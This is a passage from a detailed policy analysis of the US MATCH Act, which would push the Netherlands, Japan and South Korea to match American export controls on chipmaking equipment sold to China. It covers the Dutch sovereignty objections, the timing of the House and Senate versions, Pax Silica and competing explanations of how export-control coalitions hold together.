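Chokepoint equipment would need a licence for almost any buyer in China, and officials would presume denial. For the listed factories, officials would presume denial for anything that American law can reach, including ordinary tools and spare parts, and servicing would need a licence too. American law would reach any foreign product that contains a chip presumably made using American tools, or any controlled American content. The 25% threshold for such content, which kept ASML's EUV scanner outside American control in 2018, would fall to zero.

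The exemption for existing foreign-owned plants in China, such as those of Samsung and SK Hynix, would not cover new ones. It is unclear whether the exemption would allow servicing at the existing plants, because the definition of a countrywide control covers both exports and servicing, while the exemption mentions only exports.

As soon as the bill became law, American diplomats would start asking supplier countries to adopt these controls or others with the same practical effect. After 120 days, officials would report to Congress on the talks and on any further incentives the allies needed. After 240 days, they would either certify that every supplier country had complied or name those that had not.

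The Commerce Department would then have to extend American controls to equipment from the named countries. It could claim authority over the machines directly, withdraw the exemptions that now protect Dutch and Japanese exporters, or forbid American components in machines bound for China. The Bureau of Industry and Security would also warn the heads of the foreign toolmakers in writing of the penalties.

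An ally could have the American controls lifted by adopting equivalent ones. If American officials found that the ally had later weakened its controls, "including through licensing administration policies or practices", they would have to reimpose the American ones within 60 days. American officials would therefore keep judging how the Dutch foreign ministry handled ASML's licence applications even after the Netherlands had complied.

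The commerce secretary could extend the 240-day deadline once, by up to 60 days, with the agreement of the secretaries of state, defence and energy. They would have to certify that the delay served national security and that an ally was taking concrete steps to comply. The House version of the act would expire after five years.

### Two deadlines for the allies

The Senate bill gives allies 150 days to match American restrictions, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). The House substitute gives them 240 days. The two deadlines are easy to confuse because the Senate bill allows a longer waiver, of 90 days, which would also bring its final deadline to 240 days. The dates below assume that the bill becomes law on 1 January 2027.

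| Step | Senate bill | House substitute |
|---|---|---|
| List of machines and factories | 60 days (2 March) | 90 days (1 April) |
| Account to Congress of the diplomacy | 90 days (1 April) | 120 days (1 May) |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days (31 May) | 240 days (29 August) |
| Deadline with the longest waiver | 240 days (29 August) | 300 days (28 October) |

The House substitute gives allies more time but American officials less discretion. Under the Senate bill, officials can extend controls to an ally only after certifying that they have exhausted diplomacy and that more delay would materially undermine American security. An administration that wanted to spare the Netherlands could hesitate to make that certification, although the bill's only alternative is to certify that the Netherlands has complied. Under the House substitute, officials only have to name the country.

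Japan's controls took effect 177 days after the January 2023 agreement, and the Dutch controls after 217 days. Both governments would have missed a 150-day deadline but met a 240-day one. However, they were using existing powers. Their laws give them little authority over servicing, so they might need new legislation to match the American restrictions, which would take longer.

### Progress in Congress

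The bill's supporters hope to pass it as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The House approved its version on 22 July (Ripon Advance, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). By mid-October, the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed its own version (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). The two chambers still had to agree on a final text.

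Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026) reported on 2 December that the MATCH Act was linked to the defence bill and that Congress would vote around the middle of the month. It added that the act was almost certain to pass as long as the two remained linked. The link may have been less settled than this report suggested, since Quell in late November described lawmakers as wanting to attach the act, and the chair of the Senate Banking Committee was still endorsing the addition of chip measures on 3 December. On 4 December the Dutch government was still trying to change Congress's mind.

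Stanciuc writes that support for the bill in Washington has grown since press reports linked Nvidia's former chief executive to a businesswoman whom American officials suspect of spying for China. Those allegations have little bearing on whether ASML should be allowed to repair scanners.

### The reasons for the bill

Both versions open with a "sense of Congress", a statement of reasons that has no legal force. One way to weigh each reason is to see which binding parts of the bill depend on it.

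| Reason | Binding provisions that reflect it |
|---|---|
| AI is changing military power | None that treats AI chips differently from other advanced chips |
| Chinese chipmakers serve military-civil fusion | Near-total restrictions on their plants |
| The United States and its allies have an advantage in chip technology | The chokepoint test and the restrictions on Chinese toolmakers |
| American companies need a level playing field | The deadline for allies, the extension of controls and a limit on the waiver |

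The U.S. House substitute mentions AI only once, in the opening statement. Its controls cover advanced chips in general, including phone processors. AI may still matter more to the sponsors than this suggests, since no rule on scanners can target only AI chips.

The argument about military-civil fusion does more to shape the bill. The senators named five Chinese companies they considered especially important to military-civil fusion: CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC. The argument explains why the bill would restrict nearly everything that goes to such companies' plants, but it justifies refusing a chokepoint machine to a Chinese fab with no known defence customers only if every fab in China counts as a possible supplier to the army.

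The aim of preserving the American and allied lead explains that refusal better. A machine counts as a chokepoint if China cannot make it, regardless of what its chips could do in a weapon. This test also makes some sense for a military aim, because denying China a machine it can build just as well itself would achieve little. But the restrictions on Chinese toolmakers are mainly meant to preserve the lead, since a toolmaker is several steps away from any weapon.

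Most of what the bill would do to allies is hold their companies to the same rules as American ones. The sponsors announced it under a headline about levelling the global playing field for American technology, as the link in Stanciuc's article shows. Equal treatment can also serve security. If Tokyo Electron sells a Chinese fab the etching machine that Lam Research may not sell, Lam loses the order and China still gets its machine. However, one House clause goes further than equal treatment by forbidding officials to use the waiver in any way that would harm American companies' technological leadership over companies from allied countries. The bill would not need this clause if it were concerned only with the Chinese army.

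The MATCH Act relies on the broad claim that AI is transforming the balance of power. Neither version's statement of reasons mentions an AI race, AGI or superintelligence, although members of Congress such as John Moolenaar do talk of an AI race.

### The Dutch reply

The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was guarded at first. Answering a member of parliament's questions about the bill on 12 May, he pointed out that Congress was still considering two separate texts, that it could change both, and that neither specified which allies it meant (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, 2026). In the same answer, he put quotation marks around "harmonise" when he described what the bill would do to export controls.

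Nine days later, two Christian Democrats asked in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Bühler en Lohman (beiden CDA)* (2026) how he was working with other allies that the bill might affect. They cited a newspaper report that restrictions on ASML had come up even during the Dutch king's visit to the United States.

In June Sjoerdsma went to Washington to discuss the bill with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to Dutch IT Channel's *Minister Sjoerdsma spreekt in Washington over exportrestricties ASML*. NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) reports that it was the second such trip by Dutch cabinet members in a short time, and that he seemed mainly irritated afterward. DutchNews reported that month that the Netherlands had joined an American chip pact even as it fought the bill.

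Prime Minister Rob Jetten said in New York on 24 September that he was confident of finding a solution with the American government, according to Nieuws.nl's *Jetten rekent op oplossing voor dreigende restricties ASML* (2026). But a deal with the administration would offer limited protection if Congress passed the bill, because both versions would require the Commerce Department to act.

The foreign ministry made its objection public in November, telling POLITICO that its main worry was the bill's reach beyond American borders, Stanciuc reports. Each country sets its own export rules, a spokesperson said, and extraterritorial measures "run counter to this principle and are unacceptable between partners".

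On 26 November Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". He said the cabinet was working closely with Brussels and preparing in case the bill passed.

Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" in Paris on 2 December, standing beside President Emmanuel Macron (translation from The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten calls US MATCH Act chip restrictions 'extremely unwise'*, 2026). He argued that the United States and Europe need each other and that existing agreements were enough to address concerns about advanced technology exports. The cabinet has long said that Dutch export controls are among the strictest in Europe. That may well be true, but few European countries make comparable machines, and Congress was comparing the Dutch controls with American ones.

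The lower house then wrote directly to Congress, an unusual step for a parliament. A broad majority had passed a motion urging Congress not to adopt the bill "in this form". Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen* (2026) reports that the foreign trade committee stressed in the letter that the two countries' chip industries depend closely on each other, and warned that the legislation would replace partnership with coercion.

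The members of parliament also argued that Washington could undermine the technological advantage it wanted to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, had similarly said in October that limiting sales would only push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster. The bill's restrictions on Chinese toolmakers partly address this concern, because those rivals would find it harder to build machines without foreign parts.

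On 4 December Jetten announced that the cabinet would send Congress a letter of its own. Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026) quotes him calling the bill unwise and unnecessary, given "existing rules and agreements". He said Europe must be able to decide its own economic future. Sjoerdsma had taken the Dutch case to Lutnick in June, but by December the government was addressing Congress, which could bind Lutnick's department.

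### Brussels, Tokyo and Seoul

Sjoerdsma said he involved Brussels because the bill would affect the whole EU. The drafts support this claim, since they define a supplier country as any country that makes chokepoint equipment and is not a country of concern. Under the House substitute, chokepoint equipment includes components. Officials would have to consider optics and lasers, among other parts, so Germany could qualify through ASML's lens supplier, Carl Zeiss SMT.

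Jetten said on 4 December that several European countries were ready to act together. Dagblad010 reports that the European Commission was due to take part in a meeting in Paris on 2 December about investment and European competitiveness. But the Dutch press accounts do not quote a Commission position on the bill, and cooperation between the cabinet and Brussels does not amount to a formal EU objection.

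Those accounts do not describe any Japanese or South Korean response either, but they cover Dutch politics, so the omission is not evidence that either government has stayed silent. It is easier to establish what the bill would mean for the two countries.

Japan would face much the same demand as the Netherlands. To satisfy Congress, it would have to refuse exports of chokepoint machines by default or adopt another policy that stopped the same sales. Refusing by default would mean abandoning Nishimura's promise to permit exports that posed no military risk.

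South Korea has less authority to lose, because its toolmakers already need American licences for listed machines. Components could be a larger problem, because Korean companies sell many parts to Chinese fabs. The trade ministry briefed companies in April, soon after the bill was introduced, in keeping with its habit of preparing them for American rules rather than contesting the rules.

### What the sovereignty objection claims

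The foreign ministry holds that each state decides which goods may leave its territory. In its view, an ally may try to persuade a state but may not override that state's decision with the ally's own law. A government can hold this position and still agree that some machines should not go to China.

Suppose ASML wants to repair a scanner at a Chinese fab that makes 7-nanometre chips. In one case, the Dutch minister studies the request and refuses it. In another, the minister would allow the repair, but American law forbids it. The scanner stays broken and China loses the same number of chips either way, but the objection applies only to the second case.

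The other Dutch complaints are about what the bill contains. Sjoerdsma said that the restrictions went "far, far too far", and Jetten said that they were unnecessary. Congress could address both objections with a narrower bill, but that bill would still breach the foreign ministry's principle if it applied American law to Dutch exports. Parliament's words "in this form" are consistent with either view. The Dutch government also has a commercial reason to object, since ASML expects China to provide about a fifth of its sales this year, but that does not make the argument about authority wrong.

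Defenders of the bill can point out that allies would have the chance to act first. The U.S. Senate version describes a diplomatic agreement with positive incentives as the best and most sustainable way to align controls. Both versions accept allied policies that have the same practical effect as American ones.

This flexibility would let the Netherlands choose which law to use, but not license a chokepoint machine for a Chinese-owned phone-chip fab, even if it found no military risk. European law requires a security reason for refusing a licence, so Dutch officials would also have to defend a policy of near-automatic refusal. If they approved too many applications, the American controls would return.

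The ministry objected that each country sets its own export rules, while Jetten said that Europe must decide. These principles could conflict if the EU wanted a control that the Dutch government did not, but neither allows the United States to decide.

### Whether the allies had already given way

A supporter of the bill could answer that the allies have accepted American jurisdiction for years. South Korea did so most clearly in December 2024, when its trade ministry helped toolmakers comply with the American equipment rule. The Netherlands and Japan were exempt from that rule, so neither government had to obey or contest the American claim to authority, which remained in place.

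Compliance is weak evidence of consent, because a toolmaker that needs American parts has little choice but to comply. The Dutch government also seems to have cared who made the decisions. In 2024 it added older immersion scanners to its control list, which gave it a say over their export licences, but to get that say it had to adopt roughly the control that Washington wanted.

The phrase "unacceptable between partners" is therefore stronger than Dutch practice has been. The Netherlands has tolerated a broad American claim that Washington mostly chose not to enforce against it. It has a better case against the change in the bill, which would require American officials to enforce that claim and let them overrule Dutch licensing decisions.

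Supporters can also argue that the allies had plenty of time to act voluntarily. This is a fair point about servicing, which ASML was still providing in China more than two years after Washington asked the Dutch government to restrict it.

The argument is weaker for countrywide controls. The House substitute would give the Commerce Department up to 240 days to ensure that American countrywide controls cover all American-made chokepoint equipment, which suggests that the existing rules do not. If so, the allies could not have spent years refusing to match a standard that the United States had not fully adopted.

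An ally that considers a request and refuses it has also exercised the right to decide for itself, which the Dutch are defending. Refusing is a breach only if the ally had promised to comply. The January 2023 agreement could show whether the Netherlands promised to limit servicing, but the three governments never published it. If the Netherlands did promise, Washington has a legitimate grievance, though a broken promise would not by itself give Congress authority over Dutch exports. If it did not, the complaint that it had years to act amounts to saying that it should have agreed.

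European governments prevailed in a similar dispute in 1982, when the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline and dropped the attempt within months. ASML could not count on the same outcome, because the House substitute would let the Commerce Department restrict the American components that go into machines bound for China. A Dutch order to deliver a scanner would be of little use if ASML could not get the parts to build it.

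## Whether a change in Washington's reasons weakens cooperation

The Dutch government opposes the MATCH Act but shares some of the worry behind it. Sjoerdsma (2026) wrote to parliament on 15 June that the Netherlands agreed in general terms with its partners' security concerns about uncontrolled exports of advanced chip technology. If that shared worry holds the controls together, Washington could change much of what it says about AI without losing its allies. It could even stop talking about a race:

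1. The Netherlands and Japan adopted their controls on military and security grounds.
2. Those grounds hold whether or not China is racing to build AGI.
3. An ally goes on cooperating as long as the grounds on which it joined still hold.
4. Washington could therefore drop the race argument without losing allied support.

People who make this argument tend to leave premise 3 unstated, but the conclusion does not follow without it.

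### Testing the premises

Premise 1 is true of the reasons the two governments gave. In early 2023, Akira Amari, a former Japanese economy minister, said that Japan shared the American concern about the equipment, but that it was an open question whether Japan had to match American strictness exactly (quoted in Tech Wire Asia's *Japan remains in a state of limbo* (2023)). Premise 1 is weaker as a claim about causes, because American pressure largely explains when both governments acted.

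Despite that weakness, the argument can still hold as long as an AGI race was not among the allies' own reasons for adopting controls, and their official texts support this. The premise does not apply to South Korea, which adopted no controls on chipmaking equipment.

Premise 2 holds for the allies' stated grounds. Neither government's orders cite AI as a reason, so the ministries would not need to revise them if Chinese companies stopped pursuing AGI. An army can use advanced chips to guide missiles or process radar signals without AGI.

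AI matters more to how much control the military rationale can justify. Refusing sales to the whole country makes military sense mainly if China's army needs advanced chips in bulk, most likely for large AI systems. AI Policy Bulletin's *Dutch Export Controls Don't Go Far Enough on China* (2026) argues that continued Dutch sales and servicing harm the Netherlands' own security. Chinese chipmakers have reportedly upgraded old ASML machines to make 7-nanometre chips, which lag behind the best but can still speed up China's AI work. This argument depends on China using a great deal of AI, but it would hold even if nobody in Beijing were aiming for AGI.

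Premise 3 is the weakest, because cooperation can mean keeping old controls or agreeing to new ones. A licence requirement stays in force until a minister repeals it, and neither the Netherlands nor Japan has repealed its own. A new control needs a minister's approval, and a shared military worry has not always been enough to secure it. In April 2024, when Washington's public reason was still largely military, the Biden administration wanted limits on equipment servicing and chip chemicals, but the Dutch and Japanese governments asked for time to let existing limits take hold. They also wanted to see who won the American presidential election, according to Bloomberg's *US Faces Pushback on More China Chip Curbs as Election Nears* (2024).

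The conclusion is therefore fairly reliable for controls already in force, but much less so for the next request, when an ally also considers what the control will cost, whether Washington will stick to it and who gets to decide.

### What the race added to American requests

American officials might have asked their allies for less if there had been no AI race with China, even if no ally cared about that race. Alan Estevez, who then ran US export policy, travelled to The Hague and Tokyo in June 2024. People familiar with his plans told the South China Morning Post that his requests would highlight Chinese factories developing high-bandwidth memory, which AI processors need. The Japan Times (2024) said the trip was meant to build on the 2023 agreement to keep China from equipment that could modernise its military. These accounts can both be right, because AI helped determine which factories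 Estevez singled out, while military use was the reason for restricting them.

Members of Congress have linked the machines more directly to competition with China. In April 2026 John Moolenaar urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio to raise with the Dutch government ASML's plan to start shipping certain advanced lithography systems to China by the end of the year. He credited President Trump's first administration with recognizing that lithography exports were crucial to winning the competition with China in AI and other technology, according to the Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes* (2026).

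Talk of a race probably affected the scope and urgency of Washington's requests, but cooperation would not necessarily suffer without it. High-bandwidth memory matters to any large AI system, including one that an army runs, so controls justified only on military grounds would still cover it. Washington might drop its short deadlines and its interest in plants with no known defence customers. Officials who want the largest possible lead would regret that, but an ally that finds American requests too broad would have less to object to.

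### Whether pressure makes reasons irrelevant

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a congressional hearing in June 2025 that other countries must not undermine American controls by "backfilling". Van Gerven (2025) reports in *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs* that he threatened unilateral action if countries including the Netherlands and Japan did not comply. If threats like this lead allies to adopt controls, the reason Washington gives hardly matters.

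ChinaTalk gives some grounds for thinking that cooperation could survive a change in Washington's reasons. In 1982 European governments saw the Soviet gas pipeline as vital to their national interest, whereas the MATCH Act threatens the income of particular companies. The alliances have also survived larger quarrels, such as American threats to annex Greenland. On this view Washington could safely drop the race argument, but only because none of its arguments has much effect on whether allies cooperate.

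This view underestimates what a minister needs to give way. Dutch law requires a security reason for an export control, and a minister must also defend the control in parliament. After talks in Washington in June 2026, Sjoerdsma said that export control works best when countries cooperate out of conviction, and that cooperation under duress was very hard to explain (Nieuws.nl's *Sjoerdsma hekelt plannen VS voor nieuwe exportbeperkingen ASML* (2026)).

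Sjoerdsma had an obvious interest in saying this while lobbying against a bill, but the claim fits earlier Dutch conduct. The government gave way on EUV after American officials backed their pressure with an intelligence report, and it has resisted pressure over servicing since 2024. But servicing is worth far more to ASML than one scanner was, so the different outcomes could be due to persuasion, cost or both.

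### Three changes of reason

Washington's reasons could change in several ways, and an ally might welcome one change and resent another.

| Change | Status in December 2026 | Likely effect on allies |
|---|---|---|
| From military use to AI leadership | Happened in American policy, but not in allied orders | Little on existing controls; new requests harder to justify |
| From security to trade bargaining | Happened for AI chips, but largely not for machines | Less trust that a joint control will last |
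| From an AGI race back to military use | Hypothetical | Narrow requests easier to accept, broad ones harder to defend |

#### From military use to AI leadership

An ally can agree that China's army should not have better weapons without wanting American companies to win the AI market. Reiners (2026) writes in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* that European governments do not share the US government's interest in undermining China's AI sector. He argues that the EU benefits when Chinese developers compete with American laboratories that keep their models closed. He says Europe has become tougher on China, but mostly to defend its own industries and supplies.

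Sjoerdsma used AI as an argument against the MATCH Act. He told parliament in November 2026 that Europe could not afford to fall behind in semiconductors (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). If the contest is about leading in AI, a European minister can reply that damaging Europe's most valuable technology company would make it harder for Europe to compete.

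Washington's new reason, keeping a lead, also fits Japanese rules badly. In 2023 a Japanese official told Reuters of "an odd discomfort" with the way American rules single out China, Verdict reports. The official thought it was enough to control the item without identifying a country. A minister can defend a control on an item by describing what the item does, but a control meant to keep a lead implies a rival country.

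The change in Washington's reasons affects new controls, because an ally asked to help the United States stay ahead of China can reasonably ask what it will get in return. It has not undone any existing control.

#### From security to trade bargaining

Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in July 2025, a month after Kessler's warning about backfilling, and approved sales of the H200 that December.

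Dutch, Japanese and South Korean ministers have said very little in public about these sales, and most of the comment has come from analysts, journalists and companies. In July 2025, Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies warned that Washington might lose credibility with the Dutch and Japanese governments. He said it had urged them to match its national security controls, but "tomorrow we may decide to sell to China" for a better trade deal (Export Compliance Daily, *US Approvals of H20 Chips Seen as Hurting Export Control Talks*, 2025). Kaushik is American and was predicting how the allies would react.

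*Trump Seen Prioritizing Talks with China over Ties with Japan* (2025), from the Japanese news agency Jiji Press, contrasts Washington's approval of H200 chip sales to China with its years of pressure on Japan and the Netherlands to restrict chipmaking machines. The article quotes no Japanese official. The contrast was sharper in South Korea because Washington announced in August 2025 that it would withdraw the Korean plants' special status, weeks after agreeing to the H20 sales. Oxford Analytica expected this to upset Seoul, which had increased its investments in the United States.

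ASML cited the chip sales to defend its own sales to China. In a reply to the Dutch news programme Nieuwsuur, ASML (2025) said that the machines it supplied to Chinese chipmakers were old technology that could not make the most advanced chips. It added that China could buy advanced chips, for example from Nvidia, wherever the American government allowed it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had similarly defended the H20 by saying that it was not state of the art. If that argument justifies selling an older chip, a Dutch minister can also use it to justify selling an older scanner.

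The Dutch government has avoided the comparison. According to the Tweede Kamer, when a member asked how the government would keep ASML from becoming a pawn in America's economic struggle with China, it answered that the Netherlands takes its own decisions to protect national security. The question shows that at least one Dutch politician already doubted Washington's motives before the chip sales.

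In 2024 some Asian firms were already frustrated that Washington let Qualcomm supply chips to Huawei while it pressed allies for tighter controls, the NZ Herald reported.

Ministers who resented the sales had good reasons to keep quiet. In December 2025 Japan was quarrelling with Beijing over Taiwan, which made it a bad time to offend Washington, and South Korea had special licences to negotiate. Their silence is therefore weak evidence that the sales did no harm.

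The allies' actions are not much more informative. The last large Dutch and Japanese additions to the lists of controlled machines took effect in April and May 2025, before the H20 approval. But Washington then left its machine rules largely unchanged until at least mid-2026, so the allies had no new American list to match.

Invented figures can illustrate Kaushik's worry. Suppose an ally thinks a control is worth the lost sales only if every supplier keeps to it for three years. If there is a 5% chance each year that Washington trades away its own controls, the joint control has an 86% chance of lasting that long. If the yearly chance is 30%, it has a 34% chance. The Chinese army is equally dangerous in both cases, but the ally has far less reason to accept the lost sales when Washington is unpredictable.

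The damage from the sales is limited because Washington has not let American toolmakers sell what it asks Dutch and Japanese ones to refuse. Even so, ASML is expected to forgo a scanner sale so that a Chinese fab cannot make AI processors, while Nvidia may sell processors to the fab's likely customers. A government concerned about China's military can accept some inconsistency in an ally, but it will find it harder to explain to ASML's shareholders and employees why the American company should get the revenue.

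#### From an AGI race back to military use

Washington has not made this change. It would have little to retract from official texts, because its explanations of export controls never relied on a race to AGI. It could, however, stop describing AI as a race and return to the military case it made for the controls in 2022.

American requests would then sound more like the allies' own policy. The Standard's *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill* reports that Sjoerdsma said in June 2026 that the two countries shared the goal of keeping sensitive technology out of dangerous hands. He has told parliament that the Dutch approach is "surgical" and aimed at unwanted end use. The Dutch government could easily repeat an American argument made in those terms in an order of its own.

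The allies could also hold Washington to such an argument. Dutch officials would point out that they already check each buyer, and ask why the bill would presume denial of licences for chokepoint machines even when the buyer had no military links. Washington would have a fairly good case for ending service at SMIC's advanced plants, but a weaker one for refusing nearly everyone in China. The allies would also ask why it had licensed sales of H200 chips to companies that the Pentagon links to the Chinese military. Changing Washington's stated reasons would achieve little unless its licensing decisions changed too.

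### Pax Silica

The United States has also offered its allies cooperation on AI that is mostly about investment and supplies, through a group of governments called Pax Silica. The group covers the goods AI depends on, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The State Department leads it, under Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs.

Lokmat Times' *US forms Pax Silica with allies* lists the countries that signed the founding declaration in December 2025, and Science|Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China* adds two that had joined soon afterwards. The signatories have included:

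- **December 2025:** Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States
- **soon afterwards:** Qatar and the United Arab Emirates
- **June 2026:** Argentina, Germany and the Netherlands, and the European Commission on behalf of the EU

By August 2026 the group had 25 participating countries, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity*.

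The State Department's declared purpose is to reduce "coercive dependencies", protect the materials and capabilities behind AI, and let "aligned nations" develop and use the technology. The declaration does not name China, but its concern with bottlenecks in the AI supply chain leaves little doubt that its drafters had China in mind. American supporters have been more explicit. In January, the Washington think tank Hudson Institute held an event with Helberg, *Pax Silica* (2026), whose title included "the AI Race and Economic Security".

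Members of Pax Silica give up very little. IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026) explains that the declaration is not binding and that the Netherlands takes on no direct financial obligations. The United States has set up a $250 million fund for infrastructure and critical minerals. At the June 2026 summit, it also announced a platform to help high-value AI goods move between members and a training programme with Stanford University, according to IANS' *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) contrasts the group with the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule. Pax Silica promises trusted partners access to American technology, so far without a licensing requirement.

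#### Why the Netherlands joined

The Netherlands attended the founding summit of Pax Silica but did not sign, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*. Van Gerven (2026), in *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*, writes that it signalled early that it intended to join, then waited until the EU was on board. The Dutch minister Sjoerdsma signed in June 2026, during the same trip in which he lobbied against the MATCH Act.

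In *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance and boosts cooperation on AI* (2026), the Dutch government gave mostly economic reasons for joining. It expected safer supplies from raw materials to finished products, more financing for AI, more high-technology jobs and a stronger trading position. It also hoped to keep the country's leading role in chips. The announcement mentions neither China nor a race.

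Signing the declaration while fighting the bill was consistent, because the two affect the Dutch government very differently.

| | Pax Silica | MATCH Act |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Non-binding declaration | American law with a deadline |
| Who decides on ASML's exports | The Dutch government | The Dutch government, as long as its rules satisfy Washington |
| What the Dutch government expects from it | Investment, jobs and safer supplies | Lost sales and a weaker market position |

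South Korea is an even clearer case because it had delayed machine controls for years, yet was a founding signatory of Pax Silica. The language of AI leadership evidently did not deter these governments when it came with benefits and did not limit their powers. Their signing is weak evidence of how they would respond to a request that required a sacrifice.

The terms may become harder. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the State Department had prepared a letter to the 35 signatories of a related statement on AI, telling them to choose between the American coalition and a rival Chinese framework. Governments that joined for trade and investment would then have to weigh those gains against their dealings with Beijing.

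Washington itself has not always kept to this choice. At the June summit, a senior American diplomat said that advanced chips must stay with trusted partners, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026). By then the Commerce Department had approved H200 sales to companies with Chinese ties.

### What holds export-control coalitions together

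Analysts have explained the cohesion of these coalitions in four main ways.

One account is that countries cooperate as long as they fear the same danger. The argument in *AI Policy Bulletin* relies on this account, since it is meant to convince the Dutch that tighter controls protect the Netherlands.

In a second account, Park argues that controls burden some allied economies more than others, and that Washington must acknowledge and offset those losses if it wants the coalition to last. He also thinks the quarrel inside the Trump administration over the H20 made American policy less credible. The United States seems to have understood this concern about allies' losses in 2022. According to CSIS, it imposed its own machine controls first, partly to show that it would not ask allies to bear costs it was unwilling to bear itself. Cheong Inkyo, the South Korean minister who wanted "carrots"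 in 2024, was making a demand similar to Park's.

A third account stresses allied consent. CSIS objects that the MATCH Act would replace discreet diplomacy with a mandate, even though changes to Dutch and Japanese controls need democratic approval at home. It adds that the Bureau of Industry and Security has lost many of the experts who negotiated earlier agreements, so Washington may struggle to return to diplomacy. The need for allied consent has occasionally constrained American policy too. Fortune (2025) reports that the Biden administration dropped one proposed ban on buying American technology because Japan opposed it.

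The fourth account is pressure, which ChinaTalk thinks may well succeed where only company income is at stake.

The history of CoCom, the Cold War export-control committee, offers some support to several of these accounts. Its members cut their embargo sharply in 1954, when Britain and other European governments wanted more trade with the East, but the narrower embargo lasted another forty years. During the détente of the 1970s, the United States sought many exceptions for its own exporters, which caused resentment but did not break up the committee. Coalitions can evidently survive a good deal of inconsistency from their leader, at least when all the members fear the same army, as CoCom's members feared the Soviet army in central Europe. Neither the Netherlands nor South Korea sees China as quite that kind of threat.

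#### What each account predicts

The accounts lead to different expectations about how the Netherlands would respond if Washington asked it in 2027 to stop ASML from servicing immersion scanners at SMIC's most advanced plants.

| Account | Likely Dutch answer | Would Washington's reason matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared danger | Yes, if evidence links the plants to the Chinese army | Yes. A military reason would persuade more than AI leadership |
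| Shared costs | Yes, if Washington offsets the losses and restrains its own chip sales | Mainly if the reason makes American policy less predictable |
| Consent | Yes, after negotiation and through Dutch licences, but no to a deadline | A little. The manner of asking matters more |
| Pressure | Yes, once the threat looks real | No |

The same explanations apply to Japan and South Korea. If costs determine whether governments cooperate, Japan will be harder to persuade about best-selling tools than about specialised ones, and South Korea will ask for secure access to tools for its plants in China before it restricts parts or materials. If shared danger determines it, Japan should be the easiest of the three to persuade, since it is closest to the Chinese navy and has the worst relations with Beijing.

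Fear of a shared danger explains why the allies have kept their controls, but not why they hesitated in 2024, when Washington was still making a military case. The cost of the controls to the allies, and whether the allies consented to them, better explain what has happened since: South Korea asked for incentives, the Dutch refused to end servicing, and both countries joined Pax Silica easily. American pressure explains the Dutch reversal on EUV in 2019 and much of the timing of the 2023 controls.

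The turn to trade bargaining may also have weakened Washington's pressure by making its threats less believable. Reiners expects the White House to have discretion over how strictly it applies the MATCH Act, and notes that President Trump has tried to keep good relations with Xi Jinping. Sjoerdsma has said that if the bill passes, the Dutch message to the administration "will be to not enforce it". He would have less reason to ask this of a president who had never traded away a chip control.

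The bill's fate could soon help distinguish these explanations. If it passes and the Netherlands ends servicing just before the deadline, without offering new evidence of military use, pressure will have been the main reason. If Congress drops the bill and the Dutch government later restricts servicing at a few named plants on its own authority, consent and shared danger will look more important.
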